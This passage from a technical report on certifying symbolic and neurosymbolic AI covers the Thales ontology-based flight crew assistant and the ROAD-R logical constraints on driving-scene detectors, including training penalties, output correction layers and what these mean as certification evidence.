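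An explanation is a minimal set of statements that produces the contradiction. Here it consists of all three, because removing any one removes the contradiction. It leaves out the many other facts that a real situation would contain about the weather, other airports and the state of the engines. Software can turn the three statements into a sentence for the crew: "Lyon cannot be the landing airport because it is out of range."

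Finding what to correct is harder. The crew may need a different airport, or a faulty fuel reading may have made Lyon appear out of range. Removing either the destination or the fuel reading restores consistency, and logic alone cannot determine which to remove. Engineers have to make a safety judgement and add a preference, such as questioning the flight plan before the sensors.

The reasoner also depends on the fact about range, which conventional software has to calculate because standard OWL cannot compare two numbers, such as the distance to Lyon and the distance that the remaining fuel allows. An error in that calculation carries over into the reasoner's conclusion.

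In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the rest of the system is of little use until something removes it. A query for airports within range, for example, would formally return every airport in the ontology. The software therefore has to resolve the contradiction about Lyon before it can search for alternatives, just when the crew needs them.

### The assistant that Thales tested

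The Thales assistant is for both normal and abnormal situations. For example, it should automatically detect when the landing airport becomes unreachable, explain why and suggest diversion airports. Its ontology is written in OWL DL, a version of OWL whose restrictions guarantee that a reasoner can always reach an answer. The reasoner, HermiT, is an existing program that looks for contradictions by trying to construct a situation that fits all the statements. If every attempt fails, the statements are inconsistent.

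De Grancey and Audouy combine four reasoning tasks. The table applies them to the Lyon example.

| Task | In the Lyon example | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Query | List the airports within range | Share of right answers to possible queries |
| Consistency | Report that the statements conflict | Share of contradictions detected |
| Explanation | Show which statements conflict | How often the explanation was right and the same each time |
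| Root cause | Propose a way to remove the conflict | How often the cause was right and the same each time |

The testers wrote the test situations by hand, some with a set of variations, and introduced errors to create contradictions. The system always produced the expected output, and the same output for the same input. The result for root causes is weaker than it looks, because the testers knew which statement they had falsified. In flight, nobody knows which statement is false. For example, advice to change airports would be wrong if the fuel gauge was at fault.

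De Grancey and Audouy identify three challenges from this work. Developers must show that the ontology contains everything the function needs in its operational domain and nothing more, which is the counterpart of tracing requirements to code and back. The engineers started from a general ontology of aeronautics and cut it from 1,177 concepts to 97, and from 34,576 axioms (individual statements) to 5,989. This took considerable expertise in ontology design, which makes the result hard for others to assess.

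They tried numerical measures of an ontology's shape, with mixed success. Depth, the number of levels from the most general concept to the most specific, fell from 8 to 5, which they consider good because explanations get simpler and the reasoner has shorter paths to explore. "Tangledness", which reflects how often a concept has more than one parent, fell from 0.403 to 0.103, but they find its effect hard to understand. None of these measures would reveal that a concept the crew needs is missing.

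Verification is difficult because hand-written tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a flight allow about a billion situations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. For less critical tasks, De Grancey and Audouy would consider generating tests automatically, but they knew of no tool that generates contradictions in an ontology. For highly critical tasks, they would prefer a formal demonstration based on decidability, meaning some procedure always reaches the right yes-or-no answer in finite time.

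Such a proof would cover every possible ABox, and nobody can offer anything close to that for a camera-based network. But it would show only that the reasoner's answers follow from the statements. If nobody wrote the rule about range, the reasoner would be correct to find no contradiction about Lyon.

Finishing in "a finite time" can still be too slow. The engineers ran each test at least 100 times and found that execution time varied greatly for every task except queries, sometimes exceeding the 1,000-millisecond limit. They call this unacceptable at present. Reasoners for OWL DL are known to struggle with more than about 1,000 axioms, and the assistant has nearly six times that many. One reason is that "either-or" statements force a reasoner to try alternatives. Twenty independent two-way choices allow about a million combinations, although good reasoners avoid most of them.

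Engineers can bound a neural network's running time more easily because the network has no branches, which is also why structural coverage is meaningless for it.

The requirements on time and content conflict. To get below 1,000 axioms by trimming alone, the engineers would have to drop five of every six they had judged necessary. They planned to look at other remedies, including parallel reasoning and incremental reasoning, which reuses earlier results when only a few facts have changed.

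A timeout also needs its own requirement. If the display stays blank both when the flight plan is sound and when the reasoner has run out of time, the crew can't tell which has happened.

### Statements and their consequences

Writing the rules down preserves much of the intent behind them. Engineers can trace the rule about range to a sentence in a flight manual or to the expert who supplied it, and a reviewer can question an axiom that has no such source. A symbolic version of SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, would deliberately reject construction workers only if somebody had written a rule to do so, and a reviewer would very likely object to that rule.

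Corrections are also easier to control than in a neural network, where retraining can change any answer. Adding a statement in OWL never removes an earlier conclusion, though it may introduce a contradiction.

The explanations are useful in the cockpit for a similar reason. A pilot who reads that Lyon is out of range can check this against the fuel gauge and the distance, whereas a bare recommendation to divert gives the pilot nothing to check. The explanation is reliable only if its facts are correct, and a wrong fact may be too persuasive when it appears in a neat chain of reasoning. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little.

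The argument from readability holds for single statements but not for the behaviour of the whole system. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of the assistant's 5,989 axioms will finish in about 100 hours. But the axioms form almost 18 million pairs, and a conclusion may depend on more than two axioms. Most pairs are unrelated, and a reasoner can find some conflicts before the aircraft flies. The remaining conflicts appear only in particular situations.

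Suppose one expert states that an aircraft with a medical emergency must land at the nearest airport with a hospital close by, and another states that an aircraft with a brake fault must land on a runway of at least 3,000 metres. Both rules are sensible, and they are consistent, since the nearest airport with a hospital close by may have a long enough runway. Now suppose a passenger has a heart attack on a flight with faulty brakes, and that airport's runway is only 2,000 metres long. The reasoner finds a contradiction, although every fact is correct. A root-cause task that checks only for errors in the facts will not find the cause, which is that the experts never said which rule takes priority.

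To resolve this contradiction, the engineers have to rewrite the medical rule to include the exception, and do the same for every exception they discover later. Adding a third rule that gives priority to the brakes wouldn't work, because both original rules would still apply and contradict each other. Other kinds of logic handle priorities directly, but in them a new statement can cancel old conclusions, so corrections are no longer easy to control.

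Missing knowledge is more dangerous than a conflict because it usually produces no signal. OWL treats an unstated fact as unknown, not false. Suppose an ontology contains the rule that every landing airport has an open runway, and the facts that Lyon's north and south runways are closed. The reasoner finds no contradiction, because nothing in the ontology excludes a third runway. Somebody has to state that Lyon has no other runways. No pilot would think to say this, and an expert could easily approve both the rule and the facts without noticing the gap.

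Conventional databases usually do the opposite and treat any fact they don't list as false. Neither convention is safe for every purpose. Treating a missing fact as unknown can suppress a warning when the assistant is looking for danger, as at Lyon. The same treatment is cautious when the assistant is looking for diversion airports, because an airport with no runway information won't qualify. The designers have to choose a convention for each question, and someone who reads only the English version of a rule can't tell which they chose.

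So the claim about intent holds best for knowledge that experts already put into words, such as operating limits and procedures. It is much weaker for knowledge that they apply without stating. Data requirements for networks also omit this kind of knowledge, but a data set can still include a case that nobody thought to mention, such as a wet runway, whereas an ontology contains only what people put into it.

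### Ordinary rules and complex reasoners

Thales' *Maîtriser l’IA de confiance*, a white paper on engineering AI for critical systems, separates simple symbolic techniques from complex ones. Rule-based decision systems and simple expert systems, such as those that monitor the condition of equipment, are already part of certified products, and conventional verification suits them. Advanced reasoning engines and layered ontologies are harder to verify, and Thales wants a new certification framework for them, modelled on the W-shaped process for machine learning.

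The rule about Lyon is simple on its own. A programmer could write it as one "if" statement and test it under DO-178C. The crew assistant, with thousands of axioms and a general reasoner, is clearly complex. The white paper gives examples but no dividing line between simple and complex systems, and a rule system that gains a few rules every year could become complex without anyone classifying it that way. A practical test might be whether engineers can still list the combinations of rules that apply together and put an upper limit on their running time.

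For complex systems, Thales replaces the data in the W-shaped process with knowledge. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements on the reasoning and describe scenarios that cover the problem. They choose a way to represent the knowledge and an algorithm to reason with it, then organise what the experts know into concepts, relations and rules. To verify the system, they combine simulated scenarios with formal methods that check logical consistency. Once the system is on its final hardware, they check whether its inferences are accurate and whether it keeps up as operating conditions change. Judging by the crew assistant, that last check may be the hardest to pass.

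The process depends on how well somebody has stated the problem. In *IA de confiance*, a set of Thales slides, Mattioli (2021) includes a "formalisation" step in the engineering of every AI algorithm, whether it relies on data or on knowledge. Her steps for constraint solving, a symbolic technique, include a formal specification, while those for machine learning include data understanding and data preparation but no specification. A constraint solver can't start until somebody has written the constraints, whereas a training program will run on any labelled data. Symbolic methods therefore force developers to formalise the problem, but the formalisation can still be wrong.

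EASA has only recently addressed symbolic AI, which is new in Proposed Issue 03. The agency's announcement of that draft gives no objectives for a knowledge base or a reasoner. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rulemaking proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend the framework to knowledge-based and hybrid systems later.

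Some of EASA's general questions already apply to a crew assistant. In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA suggests that authorities ask which decisions a system may influence and what people should not use it for. For the Thales assistant, one answer to the second question would be that a crew should not treat the absence of a warning as confirmation that the flight plan is sound.

### Joining a reasoner to a learned model

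Many facts that a crew assistant could use are hard to obtain without machine learning. For example, a learned model might detect a vehicle on the runway in camera images, and the rules would then determine what follows. But the rules apply to a false fact just as they do to a true one. If a conclusion depends on 20 facts, each independently correct 99% of the time, at least one is wrong in about 18% of cases.

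The reasoner can catch some of these errors. Suppose a network reads the sign beside a runway as "09", but the ontology states that the airport's only runways are 27L and 27R. The system can reject the reading because it contradicts the ontology. If the network misreads 27L as 27R, however, the reading is consistent with the ontology, and the system doesn't catch the error. The most dangerous misreadings are often of this second kind.

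Turning a detector's output into a fact also discards its uncertainty. A detector may give a 60% chance that a vehicle is on the runway, but a fact in an OWL ontology carries no probability, so engineers have to set a threshold above which the vehicle counts as present. SMIRK's designers faced the same choice between misses and false alarms, and the rules don't help engineers make it.

Thales proposes one life cycle for both halves of a hybrid system. It begins with requirements and a description of the operating domain, which the white paper treats as a way to reconcile data with functional intent. Engineers then define where written knowledge, such as physical equations or geometric properties, informs the learned model, and where the model adds to the knowledge base. They verify each half with its own methods and test the interface between them, including with stress tests. Thales acknowledges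 that testing how the halves interact will require new strategies.

The shared description of the domain is probably the most useful part of this. For example, a vehicle detector's ODD might be limited to daylight, while the rules about blocked runways apply at any hour. At night, the reasoner would treat facts from a detector operating outside its ODD like any others. Engineers can prevent that by adding one condition to the software, which a reviewer can read, to withhold the detector's output after dark.

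They also need to make sure that both halves use words the same way. The people who labelled the detector's images may have marked every object on the runway as an obstacle, including birds, while the expert who wrote "an aircraft does not land on a runway with an obstacle" was thinking of trucks. Even if the detector matched its labels perfectly and the reasoner applied the rule correctly, the assistant would then advise a crew to divert when there was a seagull on the runway.

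## Road-scene detection with written logical constraints

A crew assistant would reason from whatever a detector reports. Developers can also apply written rules earlier, to limit what the detector may report. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents a driving data set for this purpose, with 243 logical requirements on the labels that a detector may give to the same object. For example, a traffic light cannot be labelled both red and green.

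### Writing and checking the rules

ROAD-R builds on ROAD, a set of 22 videos from the Oxford RobotCar Dataset, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and labelled them using lists of ten agents (such as "pedestrian"), 19 actions (including traffic-light colours) and 12 locations.

Each rule is a list of labels joined by "or", and any label may be negated. The traffic-light rule is

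not Red or not Green.

Of the 243 rules, 214 have this form and prevent two labels from appearing together. Most of the others limit which agents can perform an action. For example, only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross. Two rules require labels to be present: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Together, the rules reduce the number of possible label combinations from 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) to 4,985,868, or about one in 441,000.

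The researchers wrote rules by hand, removed any that followed from others, and kept only those that every label in the data set satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. Uber's designers had made roughly that assumption when they gave no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

The researchers checked their rules against the labels in the data set, and some wrong labels led them to drop the rule that an object cannot move both towards the car and away from it. In a certification project, somebody should correct the data instead.

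A rule can also be false even if it agrees with every label. One of the 243 rules is that a red traffic light cannot be amber, but British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. The annotators can't have marked that phase with both colours, or the rule would have failed the check. A detector that obeys the rule can never report this phase correctly. Another rule is that a cyclist cannot brake, which makes sense only because the definition of "brake" refers to a vehicle's brake lights. A reviewer can at least find and question such rules by reading the list.

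### How often detectors broke the rules

The researchers trained six video detectors on ROAD. They share a basic design but combine information from successive frames in different ways. For every box, a detector gives each of the 41 labels a score between 0 and 1 and reports the labels that score above a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the outputs broke at least one rule. All six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. The more accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer rules.

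Most of these outputs probably broke the rules because they lacked required labels, not because they combined incompatible ones. The violation rate rose from just over 90% at a threshold of 0.1 to 99% at 0.9. Raising the threshold only removes labels, so it cannot create a new clash such as red with green, and the increase must come from rules that require a label. A typical output also broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two.

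### A penalty during training

One remedy is to add a penalty for broken rules to the training loss. The penalty has to change gradually with the scores, so the researchers replaced "true or false" with a degree of violation between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector gives a traffic light a score of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. The table shows the degree of violation under three standard measures, where r and g are the red and green scores. The last two columns show how fast the violation grows with each score, which determines how hard training pushes that score down.

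| Measure | Violation | Value | Growth with red | Growth with green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | r × g | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | The smaller of r and g | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | r + g − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROAD-R penalty adds up the violations of all the rules and multiplies the total by a weight α, so this rule contributes 0.48α under the product measure. A common alternative, called semantic loss, uses a logarithm:

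−ln(1 − 0.48) = −ln(0.52) ≈ 0.65.

If the scores are independent probabilities, 0.52 is the probability that the light is not both colours. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the violation approaches 1, while the ROAD-R penalty for one rule never exceeds α.

Both penalties encourage compliance but do not guarantee it. Training might lower the green score to 0.55, which would reduce the logarithmic penalty to 0.58, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would still report both colours. Training also has to balance the penalty against the rest of the loss, and a detector that satisfies a rule on its training images may violate it on new ones.

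The gap between penalty and rule can be larger for longer rules. If all ten agents score 0.1 for some box, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports no agent and breaks the rule that every box must have one. But the Łukasiewicz measure adds up the scores of a rule's alternatives. Here they total 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied and the penalty is zero. This may partly explain why none of the penalties significantly reduced the number of outputs that broke a rule, which is the most important result for certification.

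### A correction after detection

The researchers' other remedy corrects the detector's output so that it always satisfies the rules. They assign a penalty to changing each label, and a solver finds the compliant output with the lowest total penalty. In the example, withdrawing either colour is enough, so if every change had the same penalty, the choice between them would be arbitrary. In the researchers' best version, the penalty is the label's average precision (how reliably the detector finds it) multiplied by the detector's confidence. If the two colours are equally reliable, the penalties are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the solver withdraws green, the label with the lower confidence.

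These penalties do not reflect the consequences of a mistake. If the scores were 0.8 for green and 0.6 for red, the solver would withdraw red, and a car might drive through a red light. A safety engineer would probably set a much higher penalty for withdrawing red, which the method allows.

The table shows the accuracy of the six detectors as frame mean average precision, a percentage that is higher when correct detections rank above false ones. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

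| Detector | Original | Łukasiewicz penalty | Correction with fewest changes | Correction by reliability and confidence | Penalty and correction by reliability and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
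| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The penalty accounted for nearly all the improvement in accuracy but did little for compliance. Correction brought full compliance with almost no effect on accuracy, if the costs were sensible. Making the fewest possible changes lowered every detector's accuracy. The researchers chose the best of several settings for each modified version, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

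In a follow-up, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) found that penalties help most when labels are scarce. The Gödel penalty raised accuracy from 26.81 to 30.76 with 20% of the labelled data, but lowered it from 33.39 to 32.16 with all of the data. They also reduced the memory needed for the calculation from an estimated 100 GiB or more to less than 25 GiB by storing only the labels that appear in each rule.

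### What happens to an unrecognised object

The rules have the unwelcome effect that the correction with the fewest changes turns every box in which no label reaches the threshold into a traffic light. Such a box breaks only two of the 243 rules, the ones that require an agent and a location. A pedestrian needs three labels to satisfy the rules: the agent, an action and a location. A traffic light needs no location, and no rule requires it to have a colour, so the single label "traffic light" is enough.

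Taking the detector's confidence into account does not necessarily help. Suppose "pedestrian", "waiting to cross" and "left pavement" each score 0.45 and "traffic light" scores 0.05. The cost of adding a label is proportional to 1 minus its score, so if all labels are equally reliable, the costs are

pedestrian: 3 × (1 − 0.45) = 1.65; traffic light: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

The solver reports a traffic light, although the detector had almost recognised a person at the kerb. In practice some labels are more reliable than others, which could change the result. The corrected score is also only just above the threshold, so later software might give the report less weight. But unlike the original output, the corrected one satisfies all 243 rules.

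Developers could discard unlabelled boxes instead. But the rules apply only to boxes, so a detector that draws none never breaks a rule, however many pedestrians it misses. A better solution would be an "unknown object" label. The ROAD-R list lacks one, so when a dog is in the road, every output that satisfies the rules is wrong.

### Building the rules into the network

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package for output correction. Developers write one rule per line in a text file, and the package builds a layer that goes at the end of a network and guarantees that its outputs satisfy the rules for any input. Developers can add the layer to a finished network, including one they cannot modify, or train the network with the layer in place so that it learns from its corrected outputs. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised average accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3%.

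The example file in that work shows how easily a rule can miss its intent. It has four labels (traffic light, red, yellow and green) and four rules:

- not TrafficLight or Red or Yellow or Green
- not TrafficLight or not Red or not Yellow
- not TrafficLight or not Red or not Green
- not TrafficLight or not Yellow or not Green.

The file is meant to require a traffic light to have exactly one colour. But every rule holds automatically when the label "traffic light" is absent, so an output of "red" and "green" without "traffic light" passes. ROAD-R avoids this because its rule against red with green applies whether or not "traffic light" is present.

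Researchers have since worked mainly on larger problems. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) write that earlier methods that guarantee compliance are too slow for large tasks, and that faster methods give up the guarantee. Their layer handles one output at a time and shifts its probabilities until an allowed value is the most likely. If a shape has to be yellow, and the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, the layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the 0.5 to 0.395 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. In a test of finding a path across a 30 by 30 map, all of the layer's paths were valid. Approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, and exact methods ran out of time.

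In this method, earlier choices restrict later ones, so the order the developers choose matters. If they treat red and green as separate yes-or-no outputs and put green first, the layer keeps green at 0.6 and has to withdraw red at 0.8. Treating colour as one output with several values would avoid this.

The adjusted probabilities are also hard to interpret. The layer raised the probability of yellow from 0.3 to 0.405 because of a rule, without new evidence from the image. According to *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026), existing layers of this general kind lack principled ways to quantify uncertainty. A regulator that wants a statistical measure of confidence, as the FAA does, could not simply use the adjusted probabilities as that measure.

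Adding up a separate training penalty for each rule ignores how the rules interact. An exact calculation accounts for this but scales poorly, because it adds up the probabilities of all the label combinations that satisfy every rule, and ROAD-R has nearly five million of them. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), an article by three researchers about their own method, explains that stopping this calculation early can push training in the wrong direction. The researchers limit the error by calculating both a lower and an upper bound. They tested the method on networks of probabilities, not on road scenes.

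### Consistent outputs can be false

CASPER's results on Sudoku show that an output can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. Every grid it produced was guaranteed to follow the rules, but only 66% were correct, compared with 25% for the strongest scalable alternative.

Rules may not tie a label to its intended meaning. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that several ways of matching labels to concepts can satisfy the same constraints. A detector that called every red light green and every green light red would never break the rule against reporting both colours at once. Labelled images normally prevent this swap, but developers often turn to rules because they have few of them.

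The rules also cover only one frame at a time. ROAD-R deals well with one difficulty from the Tempe crash, because it defines someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and its rules prevent an object from being both a pedestrian and a cyclist. But Uber's software gave the woman only one class at a time, and each was consistent by itself. Preventing the software from switching between classes would require rules about how labels may change over time.

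### Requirements before data

Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly, in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, that developers should define requirements before collecting any data and use them to guide every later step, from labelling to deployment. If the model behaved unexpectedly at any point, developers would check the requirements first, then the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect requirements to change during development, as they do in ordinary software projects.

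Their second example, besides ROAD-R, is diabetes prediction, where a patient's risk of developing the disease within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. The researchers trained several kinds of model on UK Biobank data to predict the risk for each period from one to ten years. Neural networks broke this rule at least once for more than 99% of patients, while logistic regression did so for about 20%. Researchers can identify these errors without labelled examples.

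They also ask why developers leave known rules out of the learned component when the complete system must satisfy them anyway. One answer is that separate software can enforce the rules, as ROAD-R's correction step does, but the network still interprets the scene poorly. The penalty results suggest that training with the rules can improve accuracy.

A journal reviewer asked Giunchiglia and colleagues how developers can model requirements effectively, and they replied that they had expanded their discussion of this in several sections. Requirements are hardest to model for perception. ROAD-R's rules relate labels to one another, but none helps define what a pedestrian looks like, which Delseny and colleagues found impossible to write down.

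### Possible certification evidence

Correcting a detector's output guarantees by construction that it satisfies the written constraints on every input, even inputs outside the ODD. Such a guarantee is rare for a learned component. The solvers that engineers used on the collision avoidance networks can prove similar claims about a finished network, but only for small networks and limited input regions. The correction step is conventional software, so reviewers can trace each rule to a line in a file and testers can check it. They would also need an upper limit on the step's running time. ROAD-R's corrections took about a millisecond at most, but finding the correction with the lowest total penalty can become very slow as rules are added.

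The claim is narrower than the usual requirement, "for every x in D: P(x, f(x))". ROAD-R's rules have the form

for every x: P(f(x)),

which leaves out what the camera saw. A program that labelled every box "red traffic light" without looking at the image would satisfy all 243 rules.

Even so, an applicant could use the rules in several places. They guarantee that the planning software will never receive a light that is both red and green, so its developers don't have to handle that case. They can expose labelling errors, as they did in ROAD, which would support the data checks that EASA wants. Testers can also count violations on unlabelled video, as long as they do so before the correction step hides them. The raw violations would make a poor alarm in service, though, because a monitor that rejected every output with a violation would have rejected more than 90% of the original detectors'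 outputs.

It is unclear whether any regulator or standard gives specific credit for such constraints. Neither EASA's guidance nor ISO/PAS 8800 discusses particular techniques, and EASA's proposed rules do not yet cover hybrid systems. For now, an applicant would probably have to argue for each rule individually, by naming the hazard it removes and showing that the correction does not create a worse one, for example by relabelling a pedestrian as a traffic light.
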